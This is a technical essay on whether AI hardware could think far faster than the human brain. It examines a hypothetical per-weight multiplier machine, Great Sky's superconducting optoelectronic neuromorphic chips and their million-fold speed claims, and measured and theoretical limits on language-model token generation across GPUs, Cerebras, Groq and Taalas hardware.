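The machine would therefore need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. If every multiplier completed a step in each cycle, the machine would take 1.755 billion steps per second, compared with one or two thousand for the brain. The speed-up factor would be between one and two million.

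Both results are too optimistic because each multiplier also adds its result to a running total, which counts as a second operation. Erdil gives the H100's peak as 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for 16-bit numbers, which implies about 285,000 multipliers. The machine would then need more than 600,000 times as much silicon as an H100 to run one copy of one model. That is nearly a third of the silicon in the 2 million H100s that another comment said Nvidia was going to ship in 2024.

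The speed-up factor shrinks too, because a layer needs more than one cycle. In a later comment, the engineer allowed ten cycles per layer and compared the machine with a person whose reaction takes 300 milliseconds and passes through about 187 layers of neurons. To react a million times faster, the machine would have to run at 6.25 billion cycles per second, about three and a half times the H100's rate. At the H100's rate, 187 layers would take just over a microsecond, and the speed-up factor would be about 280,000. That is still a huge number, but only a feasibility argument supports it.

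Erdil replied that a machine on the scale of the brain might need 10<sup>15</sup> multipliers, which would cover nearly 2 square kilometres at the H100's density. Light takes more than 3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so a single clock signal could not coordinate the whole die (the slab of silicon that holds a chip's circuits) more than about 300,000 times per second. That is 300 times the brain's thousand steps per second, far less than a million times.

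The engineer answered that no one would use a single clock. Modern chips already have regions with their own clocks. This machine could consist of about 10,000 dies joined by optical links, with a cluster of dies for each layer. Every region could keep its normal clock rate, and only messages between regions would take extra cycles.

This answer deals with the 300,000-cycle limit but not with the travel time. As a follow-up comment pointed out, the effect on the time per token could be similar, because each layer must wait for the previous layer's results. The designer's real advantage is that consecutive layers can sit close together, whereas a single clock signal would have to cross the whole machine every cycle.

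The engineer also underestimated the distances. The reaction-time estimate assumed one metre of cable in total, but ten thousand dies the size of an H100 would hold only about 3% of the multipliers for GPT-3, and the silicon of 310,000 H100s would cover 310 square metres laid flat. The speed-up factor would therefore be lower than 280,000, by an amount that depends on the layout. But Erdil's objection doesn't bring the machine down to human speed, because even with a single clock running at 300,000 cycles per second and ten cycles per layer, it would take 30 steps for each one the brain takes.

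The engineer did not expect anyone to build it, because the same silicon and electricity would earn more in slower systems shared by many users. The models of 2024 also tended to go wrong within minutes, and running them faster would only have made them go wrong sooner.

### What Erdil did not deny

Erdil's argument defeats the inference from clock rate to thinking speed. The A100 had a clock rate of a billion cycles per second, but the models running on it were nowhere near ten million times faster than people. Erdil gave chess as an earlier example. In 1997, programs on ordinary computers could match the best human players only if they had far more time. Another commenter doubted that extra time would have been enough, since those computers had very little memory, but on either view their fast clocks did not let them play good chess quickly.

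Yudkowsky and Soares's more careful argument partly holds, because they allow 1,000 cycles for the work of each spike. If a matrix multiplication stands in for a round of spikes, an A100 needed about six times that many cycles at its fastest and 140 times as many when it ran efficiently. The speed-up for each step then falls from 10,000 times to between 100 and 2,200 times. A model that needs many more steps than a brain would lose much of the remaining speed-up, as Erdil's figure of 50 tokens per second illustrates.

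Erdil wrote in the comments that AIs can think faster than people ("indeed, I think they can"). Another participant predicted that AIs would eventually think and act at least 10 to 100 times faster than a human. Erdil called this claim too ill-defined to be true, but would probably have agreed that for any task, some AI system with enough computing power will be 10 to 100 times faster than a person. The participant then gave the example of an AI that does everything a startup founder does at that speed, except when it has to wait for other people.

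The remaining disagreement was about where such gains would come from. Erdil expected them to come from throughput and better software, not from lower latency. Later evidence counts against Erdil's view on latency. The Cerebras system that wrote 1,500 tokens per second in 2025 took about 0.7 milliseconds per token, compared with 20 milliseconds in Erdil's calculation.

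## The claim that superconducting, light-linked hardware will outrun the brain a million times

Great Sky plans to build a machine similar to the one the engineer described to Erdil, with a separate piece of hardware for each connection in the network. But the company wants to make it from superconductors, which carry electric current without resistance when they are cold enough. Its builders call the design a superconducting optoelectronic network. Chief executive Jeff Shainline developed it with the other founders at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government research agency.

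The designers have published figures for the speed, size and energy use of most of the parts, so readers can check where the factor of a million comes from and how much of it might remain in a complete machine.

### From one artificial neuron to the next

When an artificial neuron fires, its light source sends a brief, faint pulse into a waveguide, a channel on the chip that carries light like an optical fibre. The waveguide branches to deliver a little of the light to each of the neuron's targets, which can number more than 1,000. Copper wires are less suited to this because each extra target adds an electrical load that slows the signal.

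Connecting each neuron to many others also reduces the number of steps a signal takes to cross the network. *Considerations for neuromorphic supercomputing in semiconducting and superconducting optoelectronic hardware* (Primavera and Shainline, 2021) gives the example of a randomly connected network of a million neurons. A signal from one neuron to another takes three steps on average if each neuron has 200 connections, and two if each has nearly 10,000.

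At each target, the light reaches a single-photon detector, a superconducting wire only a few nanometres thick that carries a small current. One photon, the smallest possible pulse of light, is enough to make the wire resistive, which diverts the current into a neighbouring circuit. The brightness of the pulse carries no information, since the detector either responds or doesn't. But photons arrive at random, so the light source has to send some spares. If an average of seven photons reach a detector that catches 70% of them, the chance of missing the whole pulse is:

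P(miss) = e<sup>−0.7 × 7</sup> ≈ 0.7%

The neighbouring circuit contains a Josephson junction, two superconductors separated by a thin insulating film. When the current through the junction exceeds a threshold, the junction produces tiny voltage pulses, each of which adds a little current to a superconducting loop. Engineers can adjust how much current one photon adds, which sets the strength of the connection, like a weight in an ordinary AI model. The current in the loop gradually leaks away, so the loop briefly stores a record of recent signals.

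Magnetic coupling carries the signals from all of a neuron's loops to a central circuit, which adds them up. If the total crosses a threshold, the neuron switches on its own light source and the process starts again. Switching on the light is difficult because superconducting circuits work at about a thousandth of a volt, but a semiconductor light source needs about one volt.

The superconducting parts work only at very low temperatures, so liquid helium keeps the chips at about 4 kelvin, or −269 °C. Primavera and Shainline assume that the refrigerator uses 1,000 watts for every watt of heat it removes.

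### Where the factor of a million comes from

The weak point in Yudkowsky and Soares's calculation was the number of operations a machine needs to do the work of one spike. Great Sky's design needs only one, because each circuit fires as a neuron does instead of calculating what a neuron would do. The speed-up is then the artificial neuron's firing rate divided by the real neuron's. This is an advantage of the design, but it assumes that the circuit does everything important that a neuron does.

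The detector sets the limit, since it has to recover after each photon. Superconducting neurons that communicated only by electrical signals might fire 100 billion times per second, but no single-photon detector can keep up with that. Great Sky's figure comes from Shainline (2026), in *Superconductors and Light Will Transform AI*, who writes that the detectors let neurons exchange signals up to 100 million times per second, "roughly a million times faster than biological neurons". This implies a biological rate of 100 spikes per second. Other detectors and baselines give different factors:

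| Detector | Signals per second | Speed-up over 100 spikes per second | Speed-up over 1,000 spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The type with the best manufacturing yield in 2021 | 20 million | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Shainline's 2026 figure | 100 million | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| The fastest type in 2021 | 1 billion | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The published claims have grown over time. In 2021, Primavera and Shainline wrote that a brain-sized system "may enable" computation 10,000 times faster than biology. In October 2022, NIST announced that the technology "may someday" allow artificial neural systems to run 100,000 times faster than the human brain. According to Shainline's NIST staff page, *Jeff Shainline (Assoc)*, the technology "appears capable of" matching the brain's number of neurons and connections while running 250,000 times faster. By March 2026, Great Sky was writing without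 hedging that its long-term systems "will unlock" supercomputers that run a million times faster than brains.

The growth in the factor did not require better hardware. Switching from the 20-million detector to the 100-million one multiplies the factor by 5, and lowering the biological baseline from 1,000 spikes per second to 100 multiplies it by 10.

Great Sky also uses "a million" to compare its technology with today's AI hardware. Its *News & Research* lists a headline promising intelligence "a million times faster than current approaches". Jones (2026), in *AI bubble driving interest in chip alternatives*, reports the company's claim that it can process videos more than a million times faster than conventional models on standard GPUs. Evidence for a million-fold speedup over AI hardware is not evidence for one over the brain, or vice versa.

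### What the team has built

In 2022, Shainline's team at NIST built an artificial synapse, or connection between neurons, that responded to single photons. The synapse's loop could hold a signal for times ranging from hundreds of nanoseconds to milliseconds. This demonstrated a single component, and the team had not yet put a light source on the same chip.

Two years later, Primavera and colleagues described synapses with their own memory. Four Josephson junctions store the strength of a connection beside the circuit that uses it, which avoids fetching values from separate memory, a step that takes up much of a GPU's time. Shainline writes that a memory cell can take a new value in a nanosecond and hold up to about 12 bits, which is more precision than many current AI models use. The stored values disappear if the chip warms up, so operators would have to copy them elsewhere before maintenance.

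Great Sky has since designed and made three chips. In *The History of Great Sky*, Shainline (2025) called the first "a modest network that classifies small images" and said it could handle tens of millions of frames per second. In May 2026 Shainline gave a lower figure of up to 10 million frames per second for the same chip. The second chip classified more than a million spoken words per minute, over 6,000 times the recommended pace for narration. The third has 1,008 adjustable parameters, and users can reprogram it for different tasks.

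The latest demonstration used data from a fusion experiment. In a tokamak, magnetic fields hold a superheated gas called a plasma, which can become unstable very quickly. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *First-of-a-Kind Super Intelligence Chips Successfully Analyze Fusion Plasmas* (2026) describes three tests on Great Sky's largest chip so far. (The laboratory writes "Super Intelligence" where most people would write "artificial intelligence".) In two of the tests, researchers fed the chip data from the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego, and it classified anomalies and predicted disruptions. It kept up with the data's rate of one million samples per second. In the other test, it used simulated data to predict the start of a particular instability.

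These are system demonstrations for small, specialised tasks, and the fusion work is probably the most useful. A GPU is too slow for a controller that has to react within microseconds, since an A100 needs at least 4.5 microseconds for a single matrix multiplication. The chip has not yet controlled a plasma, but DIII-D's director, Richard Buttery, said the facility was ready to integrate it during the next round of experiments.

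### Sixty million frames against thirty

In its March 2026 announcement, Great Sky said its approach processes over 60 million video frames per second, while conventional models on GPUs typically manage 30 or fewer. That is a ratio of two million, but it is not a matched comparison. The announcement gives no frame size, model or accuracy for either figure.

The figure of 60 million also appears to be a projection. In the May article, Shainline writes that a superconducting network "can analyze" about 60 million frames per second whatever their size, but the fastest result in the article is a sixth of that, for small images. Shainline compares the projected speed with that of leading video models, about one frame per second. This lowers the GPU baseline from 30 frames per second to 1, which raises the ratio to 60 million. Those models also do much more with each frame. They answer open-ended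 questions about what is happening in a video, whereas Great Sky's first chip sorted small pictures into categories.

A fairer test would run the same small network on both machines. Suppose the first chip had about 1,000 parameters, like the third, and needed about 2,000 arithmetic operations per image. Classifying 10 million images per second would then take about 20 billion operations per second, or about 1/50,000 of an H100's peak. A GPU runs such a small model inefficiently, but it could process thousands of images together and might well match the chip's throughput.

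Great Sky's chip would probably still have lower latency than an A100. The A100 would take at least 9 microseconds to run a two-layer network. If the chip finishes each image before it starts the next, it takes 0.1 microseconds, which is roughly 90 times faster. An advantage of that size is far below two million, but it would be valuable for controlling fast machinery.

For video, much of the claimed gain is throughput. An ordinary camera records about 30 frames per second, so a machine that processed 60 million frames per second could handle two million cameras at once, or an hour of recorded video in about 2 milliseconds. But for a single live camera, it could not report what was happening much sooner than a GPU that kept up with the feed.

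### Scaling to 100 trillion parameters

Shainline wrote in 2025 that the first chip's speed "won't decrease" when the company scales up to large video frames and models with 100 trillion parameters, about as many as the brain has connections. The 2025 article gives no reason. According to the May 2026 article, the speed holds because every neuron has its own direct connections, so signals never wait behind traffic from other parts of the network.

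There is good reason to expect throughput to hold up, because each layer of the network can work on one frame while the next layer works on the frame before, as on an assembly line. Making the line longer doesn't reduce the number of frames finished each second.

Latency is different, because signals take longer to cross a larger system. Shainline expects one wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across, to hold about 40 billion parameters, so a model with 100 trillion parameters would need 2,500 wafers. Arranged in a square, they would measure 15 metres on each side, and light in a waveguide or fibre would take about 75 nanoseconds to cross them. That is several times longer than the 10 nanoseconds between signals at the detectors' top speed.

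Such a delay hardly matters when the frames are independent, but in a chain of reasoning each step may have to wait for a result from the other side of the machine. The fastest fibres in the human brain carry a signal 15 centimetres in 5 milliseconds, so the machine would be about 67,000 times faster at sending a message across itself. To be a million times faster, the path would have to be under one metre. The machine's advantage would be larger if the wafers were stacked, as Shainline proposes, because the distances would be shorter. It would also be larger against most of the brain's long connections, which are slower than its fastest ones. A brain-sized machine could therefore fall well short of a million times the brain's speed on long-distance steps and still be very fast.

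The number of parameters that fit on a wafer is a bigger worry. In 2021, Primavera and Shainline estimated that a superconducting synapse would be about 30 micrometres on each side. About 80 million of those fit on one layer of a wafer, so 40 billion would need around 500 layers, and the 2021 plan had only eight. Shainline now expects finer manufacturing to increase the density of the company's present chips more than a hundredfold. A simpler synapse could also be smaller than the 2021 version, which included circuits for learning. But the memory loop alone measured 5 by 5 micrometres in the 2021 paper, and 40 billion loops of that size would still fill 14 layers.

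### Light, wiring and cold

In 2021, before they helped found the company, Primavera and Shainline wrote that no technology was ready to support optoelectronic networks with the scale and sophistication of the human brain. They added that having to combine several kinds of device made success less likely.

They regarded the light source as one of the most speculative parts. Silicon light sources are the easiest to build into a chip, but those designed for low temperatures at the time turned only about a millionth of their electrical energy into light. Switching them on with a thousandth of a volt was also a problem. In 2019, a group that included Shainline did this with a superconducting switch that becomes highly resistive when heated. The light source was on a separate chip and pulsed only 10,000 times per second, which is 10,000 times too slow for the million-fold claim.

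The light source's efficiency largely determines the electricity bill. On Carlsmith's figures, the brain's connections carry 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals per second, so a machine a million times faster would carry 10<sup>19</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup>. Primavera and Shainline estimate that each signal costs about 10<sup>−13</sup> joules, including refrigeration, if 1% of the energy reaches the detector as light:

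10<sup>19</sup> × 10<sup>−13</sup> J = 1 megawatt  
10<sup>21</sup> × 10<sup>−13</sup> J = 100 megawatts

A large data centre could supply that. With the light sources of 2021, the same machine would need 10 to 1,000 gigawatts, the output of ten to a thousand large power stations. Engineers therefore have to improve the light source several thousandfold before the million-fold machine makes sense, even in theory. Primavera and Shainline thought improvements of several orders of magnitude were possible, because the silicon emitted light far more efficiently when it was not powered electrically.

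Running a 100-trillion-parameter model at 60 million frames per second would be harder still. It would use 600 megawatts, even at 1% efficiency, if every connection carried a signal for every frame. That would fall to 6 megawatts if only one connection in a hundred were active at a time, as might happen in a brain-like network.

Another objection concerns fan-in, the number of inputs a single neuron can add up, which engineers have long considered a weakness of superconducting circuits. One analysis put the limit at around 100 inputs, while many neurons in the human cortex have about 10,000. Primavera and Shainline reply that the limit applies only if each input must be able to fire the neuron by itself, which is often unnecessary. A designer can also collect the inputs in stages, as the branches of a real neuron do. With 100 inputs per branch and 100 branches per neuron, two stages are enough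 for 10,000. This answer is convincing as a circuit design, but in 2021 experiments on superconducting neurons lagged far behind the designs.

Cooling this hardware looks expensive but feasible, judging by the following figures. Great Sky's chips work at temperatures about 100 times higher than superconducting quantum computers need, and they use ordinary helium. Shainline puts the price of a refrigerator for a system with 10 trillion parameters at about $6 million, or 20% of the equipment cost. By 2021, commercial refrigerators had removed 10 kilowatts of heat at 4.4 kelvin.

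Some outside engineers have looked at the design and support it. On 1 December 2026, Great Sky announced that imec, a major chip research centre in Belgium, had invested in the company and would work with it on chips that combine superconducting circuits with conventional transistors. This is encouraging, since imec has its own superconducting manufacturing process and knows how hard the work is. But imec now has a financial interest in the company, and the partners are aiming for "proof-of-concept chips". An investor could fund that step and still think that hardware a million times faster than the brain is very unlikely.

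### What a brain-sized machine still needs

Primavera and Shainline listed the demonstrations that engineers would have to achieve before anyone could build a machine on the scale of the human brain. The table sets the main ones beside the best results described so far:

| Requirement | Best result | Grade of support |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, reliable single-photon detectors | 20 million signals per second, with 99.7% of detectors working | Component demonstration |
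| Synapses with local memory | Single synapses that store up to about 12 bits | Component demonstration |
| A million light sources per wafer, driven by superconducting circuits | One source on a separate chip, 10,000 pulses per second (2019) | Component demonstration, at far too low a speed |
| Eight stacked layers of Josephson junctions | Two layers (by 2021) | Component demonstration |
| About 10,000 wafers linked by light | A design on paper (2021) | Feasibility argument |
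| A trained network that can think | Small networks that classify images, words and plasma data | System demonstration, for those tasks only |

Great Sky says it has now integrated the components into complete networks. That is progress since 2021, but Shainline's accounts of the three chips include no figures for the efficiency or speed of their light sources, which matter most for scaling up.

Putting all the parts on one wafer is difficult because they need different materials and processes. *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025) sets out the order of work: transistors and silicon light sources, then the links between semiconductors and superconductors, then several layers of waveguides, and finally the superconducting circuits. A mistake at any stage can spoil earlier work.

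Yield, the share of parts that work, might matter less here than in ordinary chips. With 99.7% of detectors working, a wafer with a billion of them would have three million dead ones, but the brain works even though its synapses pass on only 5% to 80% of their signals. A fault in the power supply could do more damage. Giving every synapse its own supply line would be impractical, so engineers would have to connect many circuits in series, and a single break could then cut off the current to all of them.

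The company also has to grow its networks quickly. Shainline expects models with about 100 million parameters in roughly three years, 100,000 times as many as the third chip has. In 2021, Primavera and Shainline found it hard to imagine sustained growth "without a powerful economic drive". Shainline now says networks with one million to 100 million parameters could already earn money by checking videos uploaded to social media. That plan seems sensible, and it doesn't depend on the hardware being a million times faster than the brain.

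Even a finished brain-sized machine would have to learn to think. Its wiring would be largely fixed during manufacture, so its designers would need to choose a good structure in advance, while people who train models on GPUs can try a new one at any time. Engineers can load weights into the synapses from outside or let the network's own activity change them, but nobody has shown that either method produces general intelligence in this hardware. Primavera and Shainline wrote that "watershed breakthroughs in neuroscience and algorithmic development" would be necessary before the hardware had practical uses. The fusion and speech results suggest that they were too pessimistic about small, practical uses. But the hardware is still very far from anything like human thought, since the Llama model in Branwen's example has about 70 million times as many parameters as Great Sky's third chip.

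## How fast language models run and what limits them

Great Sky's brain-sized machine doesn't exist yet, so nobody can measure its speed. The fastest language models now write thousands of tokens per second. Their speed depends mainly on how quickly the hardware can read the model's weights. Once the hardware reads them quickly enough, speed depends on how long the parts of the machine take to exchange results.

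### Reading the weights for every token

A language model handles a request in two phases. It first processes the prompt, whose tokens are all available from the start, so the chip can work on them in parallel and use each weight it reads from memory for many tokens at once. The model then writes its response one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before, so the chip has to read all the weights again for every token and uses each weight only once per read. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) explains that this leaves the arithmetic circuits idle most of the time.

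Lian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-less LLM Serving*, work through the case of a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100. Arithmetic alone would allow something like 10,000 tokens per second, but the chip can read the weights only about 145 times per second. The second number comes from a simple formula:

v ≤ B / W

Here v is the number of tokens per second in one answer, B is the memory bandwidth (how many bytes the chip can read per second), and W is the size of the weights in bytes. At 16 bits, each weight takes two bytes, so the model in this example takes up 14 gigabytes. The A100 can read 2,039 gigabytes per second, and 2,039 / 14 is about 145.

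At the same precision, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes. That fits on one of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, which have 288 gigabytes of memory each. According to Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, Cerebras advertises 43 petabytes (43 million gigabytes) per second for its latest chip and calls this roughly 2,000 times Rubin's bandwidth. A Rubin must therefore read about 21.5 terabytes per second:

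21.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> / (140 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 154 tokens per second

An H100, at 3.35 terabytes per second, would manage only 24, even if the model fitted in its memory.

Engineers can raise the bound without a faster chip by making W smaller. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 halves W, which doubles the bound. Many of the largest models also use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. Mixtral 8×7B, for example, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion of them for any one token. When a model is answering one user, W includes only the weights in use, so a model with a trillion parameters can write faster than its size suggests.

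### Memory on the chip itself

A GPU keeps a model's weights in separate memory chips next to the processor. Memory on the processor is much faster, but it takes up a lot of silicon, so most chips have very little of it. Cerebras fits more of it by making a single chip out of an entire silicon wafer. Cerebras (2026) reports that its third-generation wafer has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory and a memory bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second.

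The 140-gigabyte model needs four of these wafers. Each holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next, so only one wafer at a time is working on a given token. The bound for one answer is therefore:

21 × 10<sup>15</sup> / (140 × 10<sup>9</sup>) = 150,000 tokens per second

That would be 15,000 times the forecasters' human rate of 10 tokens per second, more than Yudkowsky and Soares's factor of 10,000. The wafers in the newer CS-4 system have twice the bandwidth, so their bound is about 307,000 tokens per second. But *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4* (Hart, 2026) gives 2,100 to 2,500 tokens per second for the CS-4 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, less than 1% of the bound.

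Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX falls short by a similar margin. This rack of 256 chips is based on designs Nvidia acquired from the startup Groq in a $20 billion deal in December 2025. Nvidia specifies that each chip has 500 megabytes of memory and reads 150 terabytes per second, enough to read its entire memory 300,000 times per second. The fastest independently measured speed for the rack is 3,431 tokens per second. Cerebras advertises a similar gap in its own marketing, with 2,000 times the bandwidth of a GPU but at most 30 times the speed.

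### Why real machines miss the bound

On GPUs, some of the loss comes from launching operations. A forward pass consists of hundreds of small operations, and the CPU has to launch each one. A launch takes about as long on a fast GPU as on a slow one, so launches waste a larger share of the fast GPU's time.

Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, measured this on four Nvidia GPUs, each running small models for a single user. On one 7-billion-parameter model with a short prompt, the L4, a slow and cheap GPU, reached 81% of its bound, while the H100 reached 27%. The H100 has 11 times the L4's bandwidth but generated text less than four times as fast.

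Chen then had the GPUs record the whole sequence of operations once and replay it, which avoids most of the launching. This made the H100 about 26% faster and the L4 only 3% faster, as one would expect if launch overhead mattered more on fast hardware. Chen attributes the H100's shortfall to this overhead, but eliminating that shortfall would have made the H100 nearly four times as fast. Even with the replay, it reached only about a third of its bound, so something else must account for most of the loss.

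The speedup from smaller weights also depends on the software. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 should make an L4 almost four times as fast. In Chen's tests, the best software made it 3.6 times as fast, while two other common packages made it 1.4 and 1.05 times as fast.

Long conversations also slow a model down. The model stores intermediate results for every token so far and has to read all of them again to write the next token. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, these results take up about a third of a megabyte per token. Patel and Singh calculate a total of 1.3 gigabytes for a context of 4,000 tokens, which is small compared with the 140 gigabytes of weights. For 128,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel, the total is 42.9 gigabytes. The upper limit on a Rubin's speed then falls from 154 tokens per second to 118.

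At 2,500 tokens per second, the Cerebras system takes 400 microseconds per token. Reading the weights takes about 3 microseconds and passing results between wafers takes less than 10, so neither explains why the speed is so low. Communication inside each wafer probably takes most of the remaining time. Each layer involves several steps in sequence, and for each step the wafer has to spread numbers across thousands of small processors and collect their partial results. If each of the model's 80 layers needs three such exchanges, and each exchange takes 0.8 microseconds, they add up to 192 microseconds, about half of the total.

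### The LIMINAL limit study

Those last two assumptions come from Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*. The team, from Nvidia's research division, wanted to know how fast hardware could run large language models if engineers did almost everything right. Their model, LIMINAL, estimates the time per token as:

t = max(t<sub>arithmetic</sub>, t<sub>memory</sub>) + t<sub>exchange</sub>

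The chips can calculate while they read, so only the slower of those two activities counts. The time for exchanging results comes on top.

For Llama-405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, the fastest system with current memory has 128 chips. Each chip holds a slice of every layer and reads 4 terabytes per second. Davies and colleagues assume three exchanges per layer, each of which takes 1.5 microseconds when more than 16 chips take part and 0.2 microseconds when fewer do. At one byte per weight, and with 126 layers, the times are roughly:

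t<sub>memory</sub> = 405 GB / (128 × 4 TB/s) ≈ 0.79 ms  
t<sub>exchange</sub> = 126 × 3 × 1.5 µs ≈ 0.57 ms

The sum is 1.36 milliseconds per token, or about 740 tokens per second. Davies and colleagues get 743 with a long context and 776 with a short one, and round the limit to 750.

Faster memory also helps less than it seems it should, because the exchanges in the second line would still take 0.57 milliseconds even with infinitely fast memory, holding the model to just under 1,800 tokens per second. Going beyond that requires shortening the exchanges as well. The 0.8 microseconds is the delay Davies and colleagues assume for a hypothetical wafer-sized chip. With various kinds of much faster memory, they find speeds of 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second at a context of 128,000 tokens. They conclude that reaching 10,000 tokens per second would require smaller models, shorter contexts or some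 way to produce several tokens at once.

These limits are generous in most respects. Davies and colleagues assume that the weights always arrive from memory when the chip needs them and that software adds no delay, whereas Chen's H100 lost most of its potential speed. They also assume that a single user has the whole machine.

For mixture-of-experts models, though, the study's speed limit looks too low. Its limit for DeepSeek-V3, about 660 tokens per second, matches the speed of a machine that reads all 671 billion of the model's weights for every token, but the model uses only about 37 billion of them per token. Reading just those would cut the memory time per token from 1.3 milliseconds to under 0.1. The limit for such models could therefore be several times higher if engineers can spread the active weights evenly over the chips.

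Few operators run models near the limit, because it would cost too much. Davies and colleagues calculate that a system running a 70-billion-parameter model with a short context could write 2,059 tokens per second for a lone user. If enough users shared the system to slow each answer to 1,913 tokens per second, it would produce nearly 30 times as much text for the same electricity. With as many users as the memory could hold, each would get only about 42 tokens per second, but total output would be about 400 times that of the lone user. Even 42 tokens per second is faster than most people need. Lian and colleagues say the industry usually aims for 10 to 20, to keep pace with a human reader.

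Customers can pay for faster output. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) report in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* that Anthropic charged six times the standard price to run Claude Opus 4.6 in a fast mode. The fast mode initially wrote more than 100 tokens per second but later slowed to about 70, compared with about 40 for the standard version.

### Guessing ahead

A model can produce more than one token per pass. Checking several tokens takes barely longer than writing one, because the chip reads the weights once either way. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one forward pass. The large model accepts the predicted tokens up to the first one that differs from the token it would have generated, and replaces that one with its own. The text is the same as if the large model had written it alone.

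The gain depends on how often the guesses are right. If the small model guesses k tokens ahead and each guess has the same chance a of being right, the average number of tokens per pass is:

(1 − a<sup>k+1</sup>) / (1 − a)

With four guesses that are each right 80% of the time, the large model produces about 3.4 tokens per pass. Guessing further ahead soon stops helping, because the average can't exceed 5 tokens per pass at 80% accuracy, or 20 at 95%, and the small model's guessing takes time. So speculative decoding can make a model a few times faster, but not hundreds of times faster on ordinary text.

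Using a separate model to guess upcoming tokens makes speed depend on what the main model is writing. NVIDIA lists this among the possible setups for its Groq 3 LPX rack. The rack's median speed was 3,431 tokens per second in a test with a very long context and 4,767 on a coding benchmark. Code is often easy to predict, which may account for part of the difference.

A more radical approach is to use a diffusion model, which starts with a rough version of a whole block of text and improves all of it over several passes, instead of writing in order. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) tried Google's DiffusionGemma, which has 26 billion parameters, on a free cloud service and got 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds, or about 550 per second. That's fast for a GPU service, though specialised chips run ordinary models even faster.

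### What people have measured

Taalas, a Canadian startup, has gone furthest in getting rid of memory reads. Its HC1 chip has the weights of a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, built permanently into its circuits, an approach that was one of Branwen's ten suggestions for cutting latency. Taalas claims more than 17,000 tokens per second per user, for prompts and answers of 1,000 tokens each. The German technology site heise online got almost 16,000 when it tried the company's public chatbot (*AI inference cast in silicon*). Running the same model, Cerebras hardware generates 1,936 tokens per second and an Nvidia H200 GPU about 230.

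Part of that lead comes from lower precision. HC1 stores its weights in a mixture of 3 and 6 bits, which makes its answers worse. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, a newsletter article by a contractor who worked on the model for Taalas, confirms the speed and the loss of quality. The contractor expects later chips to be much more accurate.

The other drawback is that each chip can run only one model, apart from small adjustments. Taalas says it can turn a new model into working hardware in about two months, but by then the model's developer may be close to releasing a better one. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, evidently thinks the approach has a future. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) reports that AMD announced in August 2026 that it would buy Taalas. Taalas has so far only simulated a set of chips running the 671-billion-parameter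 DeepSeek-R1 at 12,000 tokens per second. Reaching that speed on real chips would be a far more impressive result than the 8-billion-parameter demonstration.

Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes how Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems, tested the Groq 3 LPX. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion parameters, wrote 3,431 tokens per second with a context of 100,000 tokens, while the next-fastest public service managed 870. But the Groq system was private and handled one request at a time, while the public services were also serving other customers. On stage, Nvidia also showed the same model writing 10,996 tokens per second, a figure its presenter labelled "self-reported". Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs Gemma 4 31B* puts the model at 35 tokens per second on an ordinary service. The same model's speed can therefore vary about 100-fold, depending on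 the hardware and how many people share it.

Frontier models, the most capable ones available, are slower because they are much larger. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced in August that GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most capable model, would run on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens per second. OpenAI describes this as up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. Cerebras states that the fast and standard versions have the same weights and precision, so this comparison is cleaner than the one between HC1 and a GPU. Only selected customers could use the fast version at first. mtslive's *The Sol Also Rises* gives about 100 to 150 tokens per second for the fast modes of other leading models at the time.

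Cerebras has reported somewhat higher speeds for other large models. AI Prompt Packs' *Cerebras Runs Trillion-Parameter AI Model 7x Faster Than GPU Clouds* reports the company's figure of 981 tokens per second for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. In *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster*, Cerebras promises that the CS-4 will exceed 1,000 tokens per second on models with over 10 trillion parameters, but it names no model and gives no test. In their article on the CS-4, Xie and colleagues estimate that it runs frontier models at about 4,000 tokens per second, and that its predecessor, the CS-3, runs them at 2,000. The CS-3 estimate looks high, since GPT-5.6 Sol runs on that system at no more than 750.

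The CS-4 tests the reply to Erdil that clock rate matters for a fixed design. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* reports that its wafer appears to be the old one with the clock raised from about 1.4 to 2.8 billion cycles per second. The clock rate doubled, but the reported speed on gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, rose by only about half. Cerebras reported 3,000 tokens per second in 2025, and StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4* gives the company's new figure as more than 4,400, although the two tests may have used different settings.

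| Hardware | Model and parameters | Precision | Date | Tokens per second per user | Measured or reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 and 6 bits | February 2026 | 17,000 | Taalas |
| Taalas HC1 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 and 6 bits | 2026 | Almost 16,000 | heise online |
| Nvidia Groq 3 LPX | Gemma 4, 31 billion | Not given | August 2026 | 10,996 | Nvidia, on stage |
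| Nvidia Groq 3 LPX | Gemma 4, 31 billion | Not given | August 2026 | 3,431 | Artificial Analysis |
| Cerebras CS-4 | gpt-oss, 120 billion | Not given | August 2026 | Over 4,400 | Cerebras |
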